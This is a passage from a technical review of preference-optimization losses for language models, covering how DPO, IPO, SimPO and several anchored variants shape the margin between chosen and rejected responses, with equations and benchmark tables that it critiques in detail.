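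DPO's margins also varied greatly between runs. With no flipped labels, four random seeds gave margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 nats after 1,000 steps. The lowest is not far above the 114 nats measured with 5% noise, so a single series of runs would be weak evidence that noise lowers the margin. The effect is more convincing because it was replicated. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the margin from 465 to 44 nats on a larger set of math problems, from 257 to 41 on GSM8K, and from 160 to 46 on MBPP, a set of programming problems.

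The contrast between DPO and IPO held for all seven models tested, which came from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral and DeepSeek families. DPO's margins ended between 204 and 1,540 nats, and IPO's ended between 0.5 and 7.2. IPO's margins did not always match the target of 5 nats. When Xu and colleagues varied $\tau$ to set targets of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5 nats, the margins ended at 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9 respectively.

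The experiments give much less support to logarithmic growth. With the fitted constant, a tenfold increase in training time should add only about 100 nats. To reach 1,540 nats at step 2,000, the margin would have had to pass 1,300 within the first 20 steps. In a smaller run, the margin rose from 11 nats at step 50 to 156 at step 300, so its growth was speeding up rather than slowing down.

A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues trained with a variant of Adam, whose steps need not shrink when the gradient does. They acknowledge that this changes how fast the margin grows, but argue that it does not change whether a stopping point exists.

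### Label smoothing

Mitchell's conservative DPO, from 2023, builds the effect of flipped labels into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

The loss now treats each pair's label as correct with probability $1-\epsilon$ and flipped with probability $\epsilon$. Memorized labels are no longer a problem, because each pair has its own finite target margin, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this target is 46 nats when $\epsilon$ is 1% and 14 nats when it is 20%.

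Xu and colleagues applied the same smoothing to SimPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on UltraFeedback with five values of $\epsilon$ and one random seed.

| Smoothing, $\epsilon$ | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted stopping point | 46 | 35 | 29 | 22 | 14 |
| Final margin | 1,605 | 1,264 | 832 | 455 | 341 |
| Best preference accuracy | 52% | 52% | 51% | 49% | 51% |

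The final margins fall in the expected order, but they are 20 to 40 times larger than predicted. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the constant they fitted in the earlier tests, which would have to be much larger here.

A difference in units may also contribute. SimPO's loss uses average log-probabilities per token, so a stopping point of 29 means 29 nats per token, or 5,800 nats for two responses of 200 tokens. If the measured margins are totals for whole responses, 832 nats is about 4 per token. The run would then have ended far below its stopping point, and smoothing would have reduced the margin by weakening the push toward larger margins. For SimPO without smoothing, Xu and colleagues report only that the margin passed 500 nats and kept growing. Three of the five final margins with smoothing are above 500 nats, so this report doesn't show how much smoothing reduced the margin.

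Preference accuracy barely changed while the margin varied almost fivefold. Xu and colleagues conclude that the exact stopping point matters less than having one.

To test whether having one improves answers, they used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions, such as a required length, that a program can check. The table shows percentage scores after training on UltraFeedback, averaged over five seeds. The smoothed version of SimPO used an $\epsilon$ of 5%.

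| Loss | DeepSeek 8B | Qwen 9B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| SimPO with smoothing | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| DPO with smoothing | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| Before preference training | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |

Smoothing raised SimPO's score by 1.1 points on average, mostly because of the gain on Ministral, and lowered DPO's by 1.0. The gain on DeepSeek was within the variation between seeds. The listed target margin also differed, at 1.0 for SimPO and 0.5 for the smoothed version, so smoothing may not explain the whole difference. In another test that began with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, smoothing did not improve SimPO's preference accuracy on either of two models.

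Xu and colleagues suggest that smoothing hurts DPO because the frozen reference model already limits the margin, so smoothing only removes useful training signal. This conflicts with their equation, in which the reference model shifts the starting point but sets no limit. A simpler explanation is that the two losses measure the margin in different units. Smoothing stops DPO at a few dozen nats for the whole response, but it stops SimPO only at a few dozen nats per token, so DPO would lose much more of its training. IPO's scores fit this explanation, since IPO stops at 5 nats and hardly improved on the starting models, except on DeepSeek.

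Xu and colleagues warn against using the margin to predict answer quality, partly because it stops tracking the chosen response's probability when likelihood displacement occurs. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, the correlation between margin and accuracy was only about 0.13. They also write that accuracy peaks at margins of 10 to 30 nats and then declines, but one of their DPO runs reached a margin of 1,067 nats and still ranked 98% of the tracked training pairs correctly. They do not report the log-probabilities of chosen responses, so their experiments do not show whether stopping the margin at a finite value reduces displacement.

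### What the equation implies for RMO

We can use the same method to estimate how RMO's auxiliary term changes DPO's stopping point, a calculation that neither Ru and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues carried out. We use RMO's settings of $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = 125$, with $\beta = 0.1$, and assume that the median margin and the pair's reference margin are both zero.

The term adds its weight to the upward push from correct labels and to the downward push from flipped ones. The margin therefore stops where

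$$\beta\,\big[(1-\epsilon) - \sigma(\beta m)\big] + (1-2\epsilon)\,\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\alpha}\right)\sigma\!\left(-\frac{m}{\alpha}\right) = 0.$$

With 2% of labels flipped, the margin stops growing at about 39 nats under DPO alone and at about 213 nats with the added term. Near 213 nats, DPO's upward push from correct labels has almost vanished, but each flipped label still pushes the margin down with nearly the full weight of 0.1, which is 0.002 when averaged over all labels. The added term's upward push is as large as 0.0038 at smaller margins and falls to 0.002 only at about 213 nats, where it balances the flipped labels.

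The result depends heavily on the share of flipped labels.

| Flipped labels | DPO alone (nats) | DPO with RMO's term (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 326 |
| 2% | 39 | 213 |
| 3% | 35 | 121 |
| 5% | 29 | 42 |
| 10% | 22 | 26 |
| 20% | 14 | 15 |

When more than roughly 4% of labels are flipped, they push the margin down harder than the term can push it up, so the stopping point moves only slightly. The term therefore removes most of the natural limit on the margin for pairs where raters almost always agree, but has little effect where they often disagree. With no flipped labels, neither loss has a stopping point.

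Real pairs also do not start at a raw margin of zero, which matters because the term depends on that margin. With 2% of labels flipped, a pair with a reference margin of 140 nats (about one standard deviation in Ru and colleagues' data) would stop at a relative margin of about 77, while a pair that starts at −140 would stop at about 353. The term therefore moves pairs furthest from the reference model when that model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the preferred one.

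These stopping points depend on idealized conditions and do not predict the margins in RMO's experiments. The calculation still uses the two-response model and very small steps, and it assumes that both kinds of label affect each pair. Even in this model, the margin takes about ten times as long to reach 100 nats as to reach 39, so a normal training run might end long before the margin reaches 213. The calculation shows that the term can greatly weaken the restraint that noisy labels place on DPO, but not that chosen responses become less likely or that answers get worse.

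### When training stops in practice

A run can also stop making progress well before the loss reaches its minimum. Kruzhilov (2026) studied how this affects the choice of $\beta$ in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. A smaller $\beta$ should let the policy move further from the reference model, but it also shrinks DPO's gradient. If $\beta$ is too small, the policy hardly moves.

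Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively ends once its weight falls below a tolerance, written $\kappa$ here. The tolerance stands for random variation between batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \kappa$ gives the margin at which training stops:

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\kappa} - 1\right).$$

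If $\beta$ is at most $2\kappa$, the gradient is too weak from the start to move the policy. The final margin is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\kappa$ and shrinks at higher values. Raising the learning rate lowers the tolerance $\kappa$, because the same gradient then moves the policy further, so the final margin depends on both the learning rate and $\beta$.

Kruzhilov tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The KL divergence from the reference model barely changed at the lowest $\beta$, 0.0005. It reached 0.83 nats per token at a $\beta$ of 0.002, but only 0.54 at 0.01. The results suggest a tolerance of about 0.0006. With that tolerance, the formula gives a margin of 424 nats for a $\beta$ of 0.002, 275 for 0.01 and 51 for 0.1, though Kruzhilov treats such figures as upper limits for a single pair.

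Adam offsets much of this effect by rescaling the gradient. Kruzhilov estimates that Adam almost fully compensates for $\beta$ in the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2, and that the suppression returns only when $\beta$ is around 0.00001 or below. The peak at an intermediate $\beta$ therefore appears mainly with plain gradient descent, but learning rate and training length still affect the final margin under either optimizer.

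Policies with similar losses can also differ greatly. On UltraFeedback, one run used a $\beta$ of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and another used twice the $\beta$ and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, because the DPO loss depends only on the product $\beta m$, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 differed by about 14 points.

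Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by $\beta$ and subtract a constant, which leaves its minimum unchanged:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta m}}{2}.$$

The push on a pair is now $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at one half for every $\beta$. Training stops when the margin $m$ reaches $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}$. This is the formula for flipped labels with the tolerance $\kappa$ in place of the noise rate. Kruzhilov does not claim that the new loss gives better answers. It did not differ significantly from DPO in eight paired runs on HelpSteer3, with learning rates adjusted to match.

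A tolerance also changes the estimate for RMO. With 2% of labels flipped, ending training when the average push falls below 0.0006 lowers the stopping point from 39 to about 36 nats for DPO, and from 213 to about 161 nats with the added term. The tolerance comes from a different model and optimizer, so these numbers only illustrate that a finite training run can narrow the gap between the two stopping points without closing it.

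## Loss terms that hold up the chosen response's probability

The margin can widen while the chosen response becomes more likely or while both responses become less likely, and a loss that depends only on the margin has the same value in both cases if the margin is the same. The remedies below change the loss itself, whereas filtering out similar pairs changes the data and reward calibration changes the gradient. Some add an anchoring term that rewards or protects the chosen response's probability, and others weaken the downward push on the rejected response.

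In the formulas, $\ell_+$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response's probability to its probability under the reference model, and $\ell_-$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The relative margin is $m = \ell_+ - \ell_-$.

### The remedies of 2024

The simplest remedy adds the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m) - \alpha \log \pi(y^+ \mid x).$$

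The chosen response's weight is then $\beta\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$, while the rejected response's is still $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. With the common settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the supervised part is 20 times as strong as DPO's part at the start of training. This ratio then grows, because DPO's weight shrinks while $\alpha$ stays fixed. Cho and colleagues warn that the supervised part can then dominate training and pull the policy far from the reference model.

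A small $\alpha$ only delays this. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and the example gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(1.2, 0.5)$, the ratio of the two weights starts at 1.2, the bottom of the disentanglement band. It passes the top, 1.41, at a margin of about 11 nats, after which both responses become more likely. The margin stops growing at about 26 nats, because in this example a step that raises the chosen response's log-probability raises that of the similar rejected response even more. A supervised term can therefore limit the margin as well as hold up the chosen response's probability.

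DPO-Positive, also from 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[m - \lambda \max(0, -\ell_+)\big]\Big).$$

When the chosen response's probability is below its reference value, its weight is $1 + \lambda$ times the rejected response's. The penalty can stop the probability from falling, but it doesn't help raise it above the reference value, where the loss is the same as DPO's. In a small artificial problem, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive left one chosen response almost exactly at its reference probability and mainly lowered the probability of the rejected one.

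Their own remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_+ - \log(\lambda e^{\ell_-} + 1 - \lambda)\big]\Big).$$

With the recommended value of $\lambda = 0.5$, sending the rejected response's probability to zero adds only 0.69 nats to the margin inside the loss, so any further increase has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. If the loss on a single pair never rises during training, the chosen response provably keeps at least half its reference probability.

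Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with all four losses. The table shows scores in percent on IFEval's instructions and GSM8K's math problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of almost 2 points, and differences between scores are weak evidence. In a separate run of 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses, whereas the three remedies raised the chosen response's and lowered the rejected one's. A loss can therefore widen the margin on training pairs without making the chosen response less likely.

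### DPO-Shift: a weaker push on the rejected response

DPO-Shift has no separate anchoring term. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a coefficient $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \ell_+ - f \beta \ell_-\big).$$

(These are not the Yang and colleagues who proposed constrained preference optimization.) The coefficient gives different losses to the two endings in the earlier example, which had the same DPO loss. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $f = 0.5$, the loss is 0.049 for the ending in which the chosen response rises and 0.313 for the one in which it falls. With $f = 0.95$, the losses are 0.0082 and 0.0100, so the better ending has only a slightly lower loss.

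Their theorem compares one small step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same starting point. In the notation of the one-step analysis, the chosen response's log-probability ends up higher than under DPO by

$$\eta c\,(1 - f)\; g_+ \cdot g_-,$$

and the margin changes by an additional

$$\eta c\,(1 - f)\,\big(g_+ \cdot g_- - |g_-|^2\big).$$

The first quantity is positive whenever the two gradients point in similar directions. The second is negative, and the margin grows more slowly, whenever the rejected response's gradient is longer than its overlap with the chosen response's gradient. The result holds strictly only at the first step, because $f$ later changes the pair's weight $c$ too.

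For the same example gradients, the table shows the changes per step in multiples of $\eta c$.

| $f$ | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.20 | −0.49 | +0.29 |
| 0.95 | −0.14 | −0.41 | +0.27 |
| 0.75 | +0.10 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| 0.60 | +0.28 | +0.19 | +0.09 |

An $f$ close to 1 only slows the fall in the chosen response's probability here. Stopping the fall requires an $f$ of 0.83 or less, which reduces the margin's growth by more than a quarter.

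Yang and colleagues calculated the gradient products for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback's test pairs. The first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%, so the trade-off is common but not universal. If the model they measured was also the reference model, their averages imply that, compared with a DPO step, the first step leaves the margin roughly 4 nats smaller for every nat by which it leaves the chosen response's log-probability higher. Pairs with very large gradients may dominate those averages.

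They then trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B with values of $f$ from 0.5 to 0.99. As $f$ fell, chosen responses became more likely and preference accuracy dropped. At 0.9 and 0.95, accuracy and margins were almost the same as DPO's, and even at 0.99 the distribution of chosen log-probabilities was visibly higher than DPO's. With $f = 0.95$, the perplexity of held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical token probability, so a typical token had a probability of about 22% after DPO-Shift and 5% after DPO.

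Raising the coefficient $f$ to 1.05 made the Llama model produce unreadable text. When $f$ is above 1, the loss falls if both responses become less likely by the same amount, so training directly rewards displacement.

The effect on answers is less clear. The table gives some of the scores on MT-Bench, where the maximum is 10.

| Coefficient | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
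| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Seven of the 16 fixed or changing coefficients beat DPO on Llama, and three did on Qwen. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the best of 16 runs would probably beat a single DPO run by chance. The low scores at 0.5 are more informative than these wins. Scores on both models fall fairly steadily as $f$ drops below 0.8, so protecting the chosen response too strongly makes answers worse.

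Yang and colleagues also had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compare the answers, and DPO-Shift consistently won when $f$ was close to 1. But the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and had to consider which response was closer to it in meaning. That criterion favors a model that keeps chosen responses likely, so the result is not independent evidence of better answers.

### SLIME: a wide target with two anchors

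DPO-Shift gives up some margin to protect the chosen response. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, instead set a wide target margin and protect both responses with separate terms. Their loss has three parts and no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_w + \mathcal{L}_l + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}.$$

The first part is a supervised term on the chosen response,

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\lambda_w \log \pi(y^+ \mid x).$$

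The second is a penalty on unlikely tokens in the rejected response, averaged over its tokens $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_l = \lambda_l\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\text{softplus}\big(-\log \pi(t) - \delta\big)^p\Big], \qquad \text{softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^z).$$

Afanasyev and Iov argue that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing all their tokens can damage the model's grammar and reasoning. They set $\delta$ to 1.25 and $p$ to 2.5, which makes the penalty small for likely tokens and steep for tokens with probabilities well below 29%.

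The third part widens the margin $\Delta$ between the two responses. It multiplies a hinge, which reaches zero at a hard target $m_h$, by a sigmoid centered on a soft target $m_s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \lambda_d\, \max(0,\, m_h - \Delta)\; \sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big).$$

The hard target is 1.5, the soft target is 1.0 and $\kappa$ is 2.5. Afanasyev and Iov average log-probabilities over tokens in their gradient analysis, so the targets are apparently in nats per token. The hard target is nearly twice SimPO's highest tuned target. A model that meets it makes a typical chosen token 4.5 times as likely as a typical rejected one.

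With $\lambda_w = \lambda_l = 0.1$ and $\lambda_d = 1$, the margin term pushes the two responses apart with a weight of about 1.19 when the margin is zero, nearly 12 times the supervised term's 0.1. This weight falls to 0.81 at the soft target and 0.22 just below the hard target, then drops to zero at the hard target. The penalty pushes a rejected token's probability up with a weight of 0.05 when that probability is 37%, 0.29 at 10% and 1.5 at 1%. Below about 1.6%, the penalty is stronger than the margin term even at the start, so training makes those rejected tokens more likely.

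The anchors do not guarantee that the chosen response's probability rises. If the rejected response's tokens each have a probability of 37%, the ratio of the upward to the downward weight starts at about 1.13, below the 1.2 at which the chosen response's probability stops falling in the two-parameter example.

Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned three base models on a third of UltraFeedback, then trained each on the remaining pairs with DPO, SimPO or SLIME. Each cell gives the MT-Bench score followed by the Arena-Hard win rate in percent.

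| Model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.56 / 7.5 | 4.92 / 11.1 | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.49 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 / 32.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.93 / 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.71 / 7.6 | 5.15 / 11.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score after preference training on all three models, by 0.2 to 1.0 points. On Arena-Hard it scored below DPO on Llama and slightly above it on the other two, and the error ranges overlap in all three comparisons. SimPO fell to 0.7% on Gemma, which looks like a failed run. Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's poor results to falling likelihood, but they infer this from the benchmark scores. They report no log-probabilities or margins for any method, so their results don't show whether SLIME achieved the combination it was designed for.

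### What SLIME's ablations separate

The ablations, all on Gemma3-4B, remove one component at a time.

| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the supervised term | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| Without the penalty on rejected tokens | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the soft target | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the hard target | 5.90 | 12.4 |

Removing the supervised term hurt most on both tests and brought the MT-Bench score down almost to DPO's. The other MT-Bench differences, between 0.25 and 0.41 points, may be noise. When Afanasyev and Iov varied the exponent $p$, they got scores of 5.76 at 2.0, 6.15 at 2.5 and 5.66 at 3.0. The sharp peak at 2.5, the default value, is more likely to be variation between single runs than a real optimum.

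These tests show how the margin term performs without each anchor, but not how the anchors perform without the margin term, because every version keeps at least one of the margin term's two factors. The fine-tuned model can't replace a run with only the anchors, because it was not trained on the chosen responses in the other two thirds of the data. Some or all of SLIME's advantage over DPO could come from extra supervised learning on those responses.

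Removing the hinge, and with it the hard target, leaves $\sigma(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s))$, which has the same shape as RMO's auxiliary term and keeps pushing the margin wider without limit. With both anchors in place, this version scored only slightly lower than the full loss, so the unlimited push did no obvious damage in that run.

### SquaredPO: a penalty that is lowest at the reference

Two other groups trace displacement to DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, generalize the KL divergence to

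$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right),$$

where $f$ is now a function. Setting $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, where a response has 37% of its reference probability. Over all possible responses, that does no harm, because the probabilities sum to one and cannot all fall. Over only the responses in the dataset, they can.

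Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers every response or just those in the data. With the narrower penalty, if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best policy gives each response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability. Avoiding this requires an $f$ whose minimum is at $t = 1$ or above. They call such functions displacement-resistant, though they prove only that the condition is necessary.

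SquaredPO uses $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_+ e^{-\ell_+} - \ell_- e^{-\ell_-}\big]\Big).$$

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with either DPO or SquaredPO to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with the original model's. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's was 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%. Chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

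Win rates near 50% also mean that SquaredPO hardly improved on the original model. With the $\beta$ of 0.01 used in the experiments, DPO needs a relative margin of 500 nats to reach a reward gap of 5. SquaredPO reaches the same gap when the rejected response's log-probability falls by 4.7 nats and the chosen one's stays the same. Its stability may therefore come largely from stopping much earlier, and DPO with a higher $\beta$ would be a fairer comparison. After one pass, when DPO had not yet deteriorated, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 29.6% for DPO and 29.2% for SquaredPO.

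### Proximalized preference optimization: restoring the full regularizer

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, reach a similar diagnosis by splitting the DPO loss in two. One part, the optimizer, raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often raters prefer it. The other, the regularizer, penalizes differences between the implicit rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ of two responses:

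$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big[4\,\sigma(r_1 - r_2)\,\sigma(r_2 - r_1)\big].$$

The regularizer needs no preference labels, so it could cover every possible response, which would keep the policy near the reference model. Standard DPO applies it only to labeled pairs. In that simplified form, the regularizer depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the probabilities of both responses can fall together.

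Comparing all possible responses is impossible, so Guo and colleagues group all unlabeled responses into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labeled responses. For ordinary long responses, that probability is practically 1 under both the trained model and the reference model, so the hyper response's reward is practically zero. Comparing a labeled response with it therefore penalizes that response's own distance from the reference model, which in effect anchors the chosen and rejected responses separately.

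They prove that, at the optimum, the chosen response is more likely than under the reference model. The ratio of the two probabilities is highest for the chosen response, lower for unlabeled responses, and lowest for the rejected response. They also report that preferred responses became more likely in training. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, the method had a length-controlled win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.4% for DPO, but its raw win rate was 19.6%, compared with 19.8% for DPO. The gap was larger on IFEval, where the method scored 29.0% and DPO scored 19.2%. These are each method's best results over a range of $\beta$ values.

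### The price in margin

Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies on Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic HH. Alongside their own Gradient-Gated DPO, they tested Cal-DPO, a 2024 method that adds squared terms pulling $\ell_+$ toward a fixed positive value and $\ell_-$ toward the corresponding negative one. The table shows changes in nats.

| Loss | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
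|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, whole response | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, least likely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Every loss that made chosen responses more likely produced a margin at least 38% smaller than DPO's. IPO prevented most of the fall in the chosen responses' probability without an anchoring term, and it ended with the same margin as the first gated version. That gated version left the chosen responses' log-probability only 2.1 nats higher than IPO did, but 13.1 nats higher than DPO did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a smaller margin rather than from protecting the chosen response. Stopping DPO when its margin reached 8.5 nats would show how much of the benefit comes from the smaller margin.

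The second gated version uses the least likely tenth of the rejected response's tokens to decide how far to weaken the downward push. At its default settings, the gate can't fall below 0.44, and it averaged between 0.58 and 0.69. The first version can reduce the push almost to zero, so the second is closer to a constant gate, but it protected the chosen responses equally well. This suggests that the balance between the two pushes matters more than detecting when a rejected response has become unlikely. It may also explain DPO-Shift's poor result, since a coefficient near 1, as Yang and colleagues recommend, weakens the push much less than a gate of 0.6.

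The sizes of these effects are uncertain. In a separate set of runs with the same amount of training, Mouiche and Bahi report a fall of 4.84 nats for DPO instead of 11.90, and a rise of 3.50 for the first gated version instead of 1.17.

A smaller margin did not clearly make answers worse. In 32 comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts, gated models had win rates of 52.0% to 68.7% against models trained with the same losses but no gate. Each comparison used only 30 prompts, judged twice, and the judge again chose the answer closer in meaning to a reference. Preference accuracy can also fall only slightly, as it did in DPO-Shift with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.95. At a coefficient of 0.5, which protects the chosen response's probability much more strongly, both answer quality and preference accuracy dropped.

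## Whether a less likely chosen response means worse answers

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the chosen responses became much less likely both in the run that reduced refusals and in the filtered run that increased them. A fall in their likelihood therefore does not by itself show that a model's answers have become worse. Some researchers argue that a moderate fall is normal in preference training, or even useful.

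### Why some fall is expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a one-line argument. Many developers fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before they run DPO. If this works perfectly, the chosen responses look like samples from the reference model, and their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

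This average is, by definition, the KL divergence with the sign reversed. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the average starts at zero, and any change to the policy's probabilities lowers it, whatever loss caused the change.

The argument depends on its premise. Let $p_+$ be the distribution that the chosen responses really come from. The same algebra then gives

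$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_+}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p_+ \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_+ \,\|\, \pi).$$

The average log-probability of the chosen responses falls only if the policy ends up further from their distribution than the reference model was. If the reference model already matches that distribution, any change in the policy's distribution moves it further away.

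Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and A is better. The original model gives each answer half the time. Raters compare two samples and choose the better one, so 75% of the chosen responses are A.

| Share of A in the reference model | Share of A after preference training | Change in chosen log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | +0.12 |
| 75% | 90% | −0.09 |
| 75% | 50% | −0.13 |

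In the first row, the developers skip fine-tuning, and the chosen responses become more likely on average. In the second, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, and improving the model further makes those responses less likely. In the third, the model gets worse, and the chosen responses also become less likely on average. The argument explains why a fall in likelihood is normal, but we can't tell from the fall alone whether the model improved or got worse.

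Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with and without fine-tuning it first. When they fine-tuned it first, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the average reward showed no clear trend, and the chosen responses stayed more likely than at the start.

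This fits the argument, but the premise that chosen responses are distributed like the reference model's samples holds only approximately in practice. Mouiche and Bahi's gated loss made chosen responses more likely on average, which would be impossible if the premise held exactly. Fine-tuning is also not the only cause of a fall in likelihood, because Razin and colleagues saw chosen tokens lose probability in models trained without it.

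### The entropy account

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, offer another reason to expect a fall. They treat preference training as a Bayesian update and ask what information would turn the reference model into the trained policy. They represent that information by a distribution over responses, in proportion to how much training multiplied each one's probability:

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

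The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The entropy of $q$ measures how widely $q$ spreads probability over responses. Won and colleagues argue that if $q$ has lower entropy than the reference model, training reinforces what the model already tends to write. If $q$ has higher entropy, training smooths the policy by moving probability from its most likely responses to a wider range. Chosen responses are often among the most likely ones, so smoothing lowers their probability.

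They expect smoothing when a task has many aspects, such as responding to general instructions with answers that are helpful, safe and well written. To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Pro, another instruction dataset. They estimated the entropy of $q$ at 464 to 696 nats on UltraFeedback, depending on $\beta$, compared with 375 for the reference model. On Magpie-Pro, the estimates were 694 to 882 nats, compared with 418. As they predicted, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses on both datasets.

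However, high entropy in $q$ does not by itself show smoothing. If training changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and $q$ is uniform, which gives it the highest possible entropy. Small changes of any kind therefore give high entropy. For example, take a reference model that gives three responses probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, with an entropy of 0.80 nats. Smoothing them to 50%, 30% and 20% gives $q$ an entropy of 1.02 nats. Sharpening them to 83%, 13% and 4% gives $q$ an entropy of 1.00 nats, which is also above the reference model's. Won and colleagues support their rule with a qualitative argument rather than a proof, and this example contradicts the rule.

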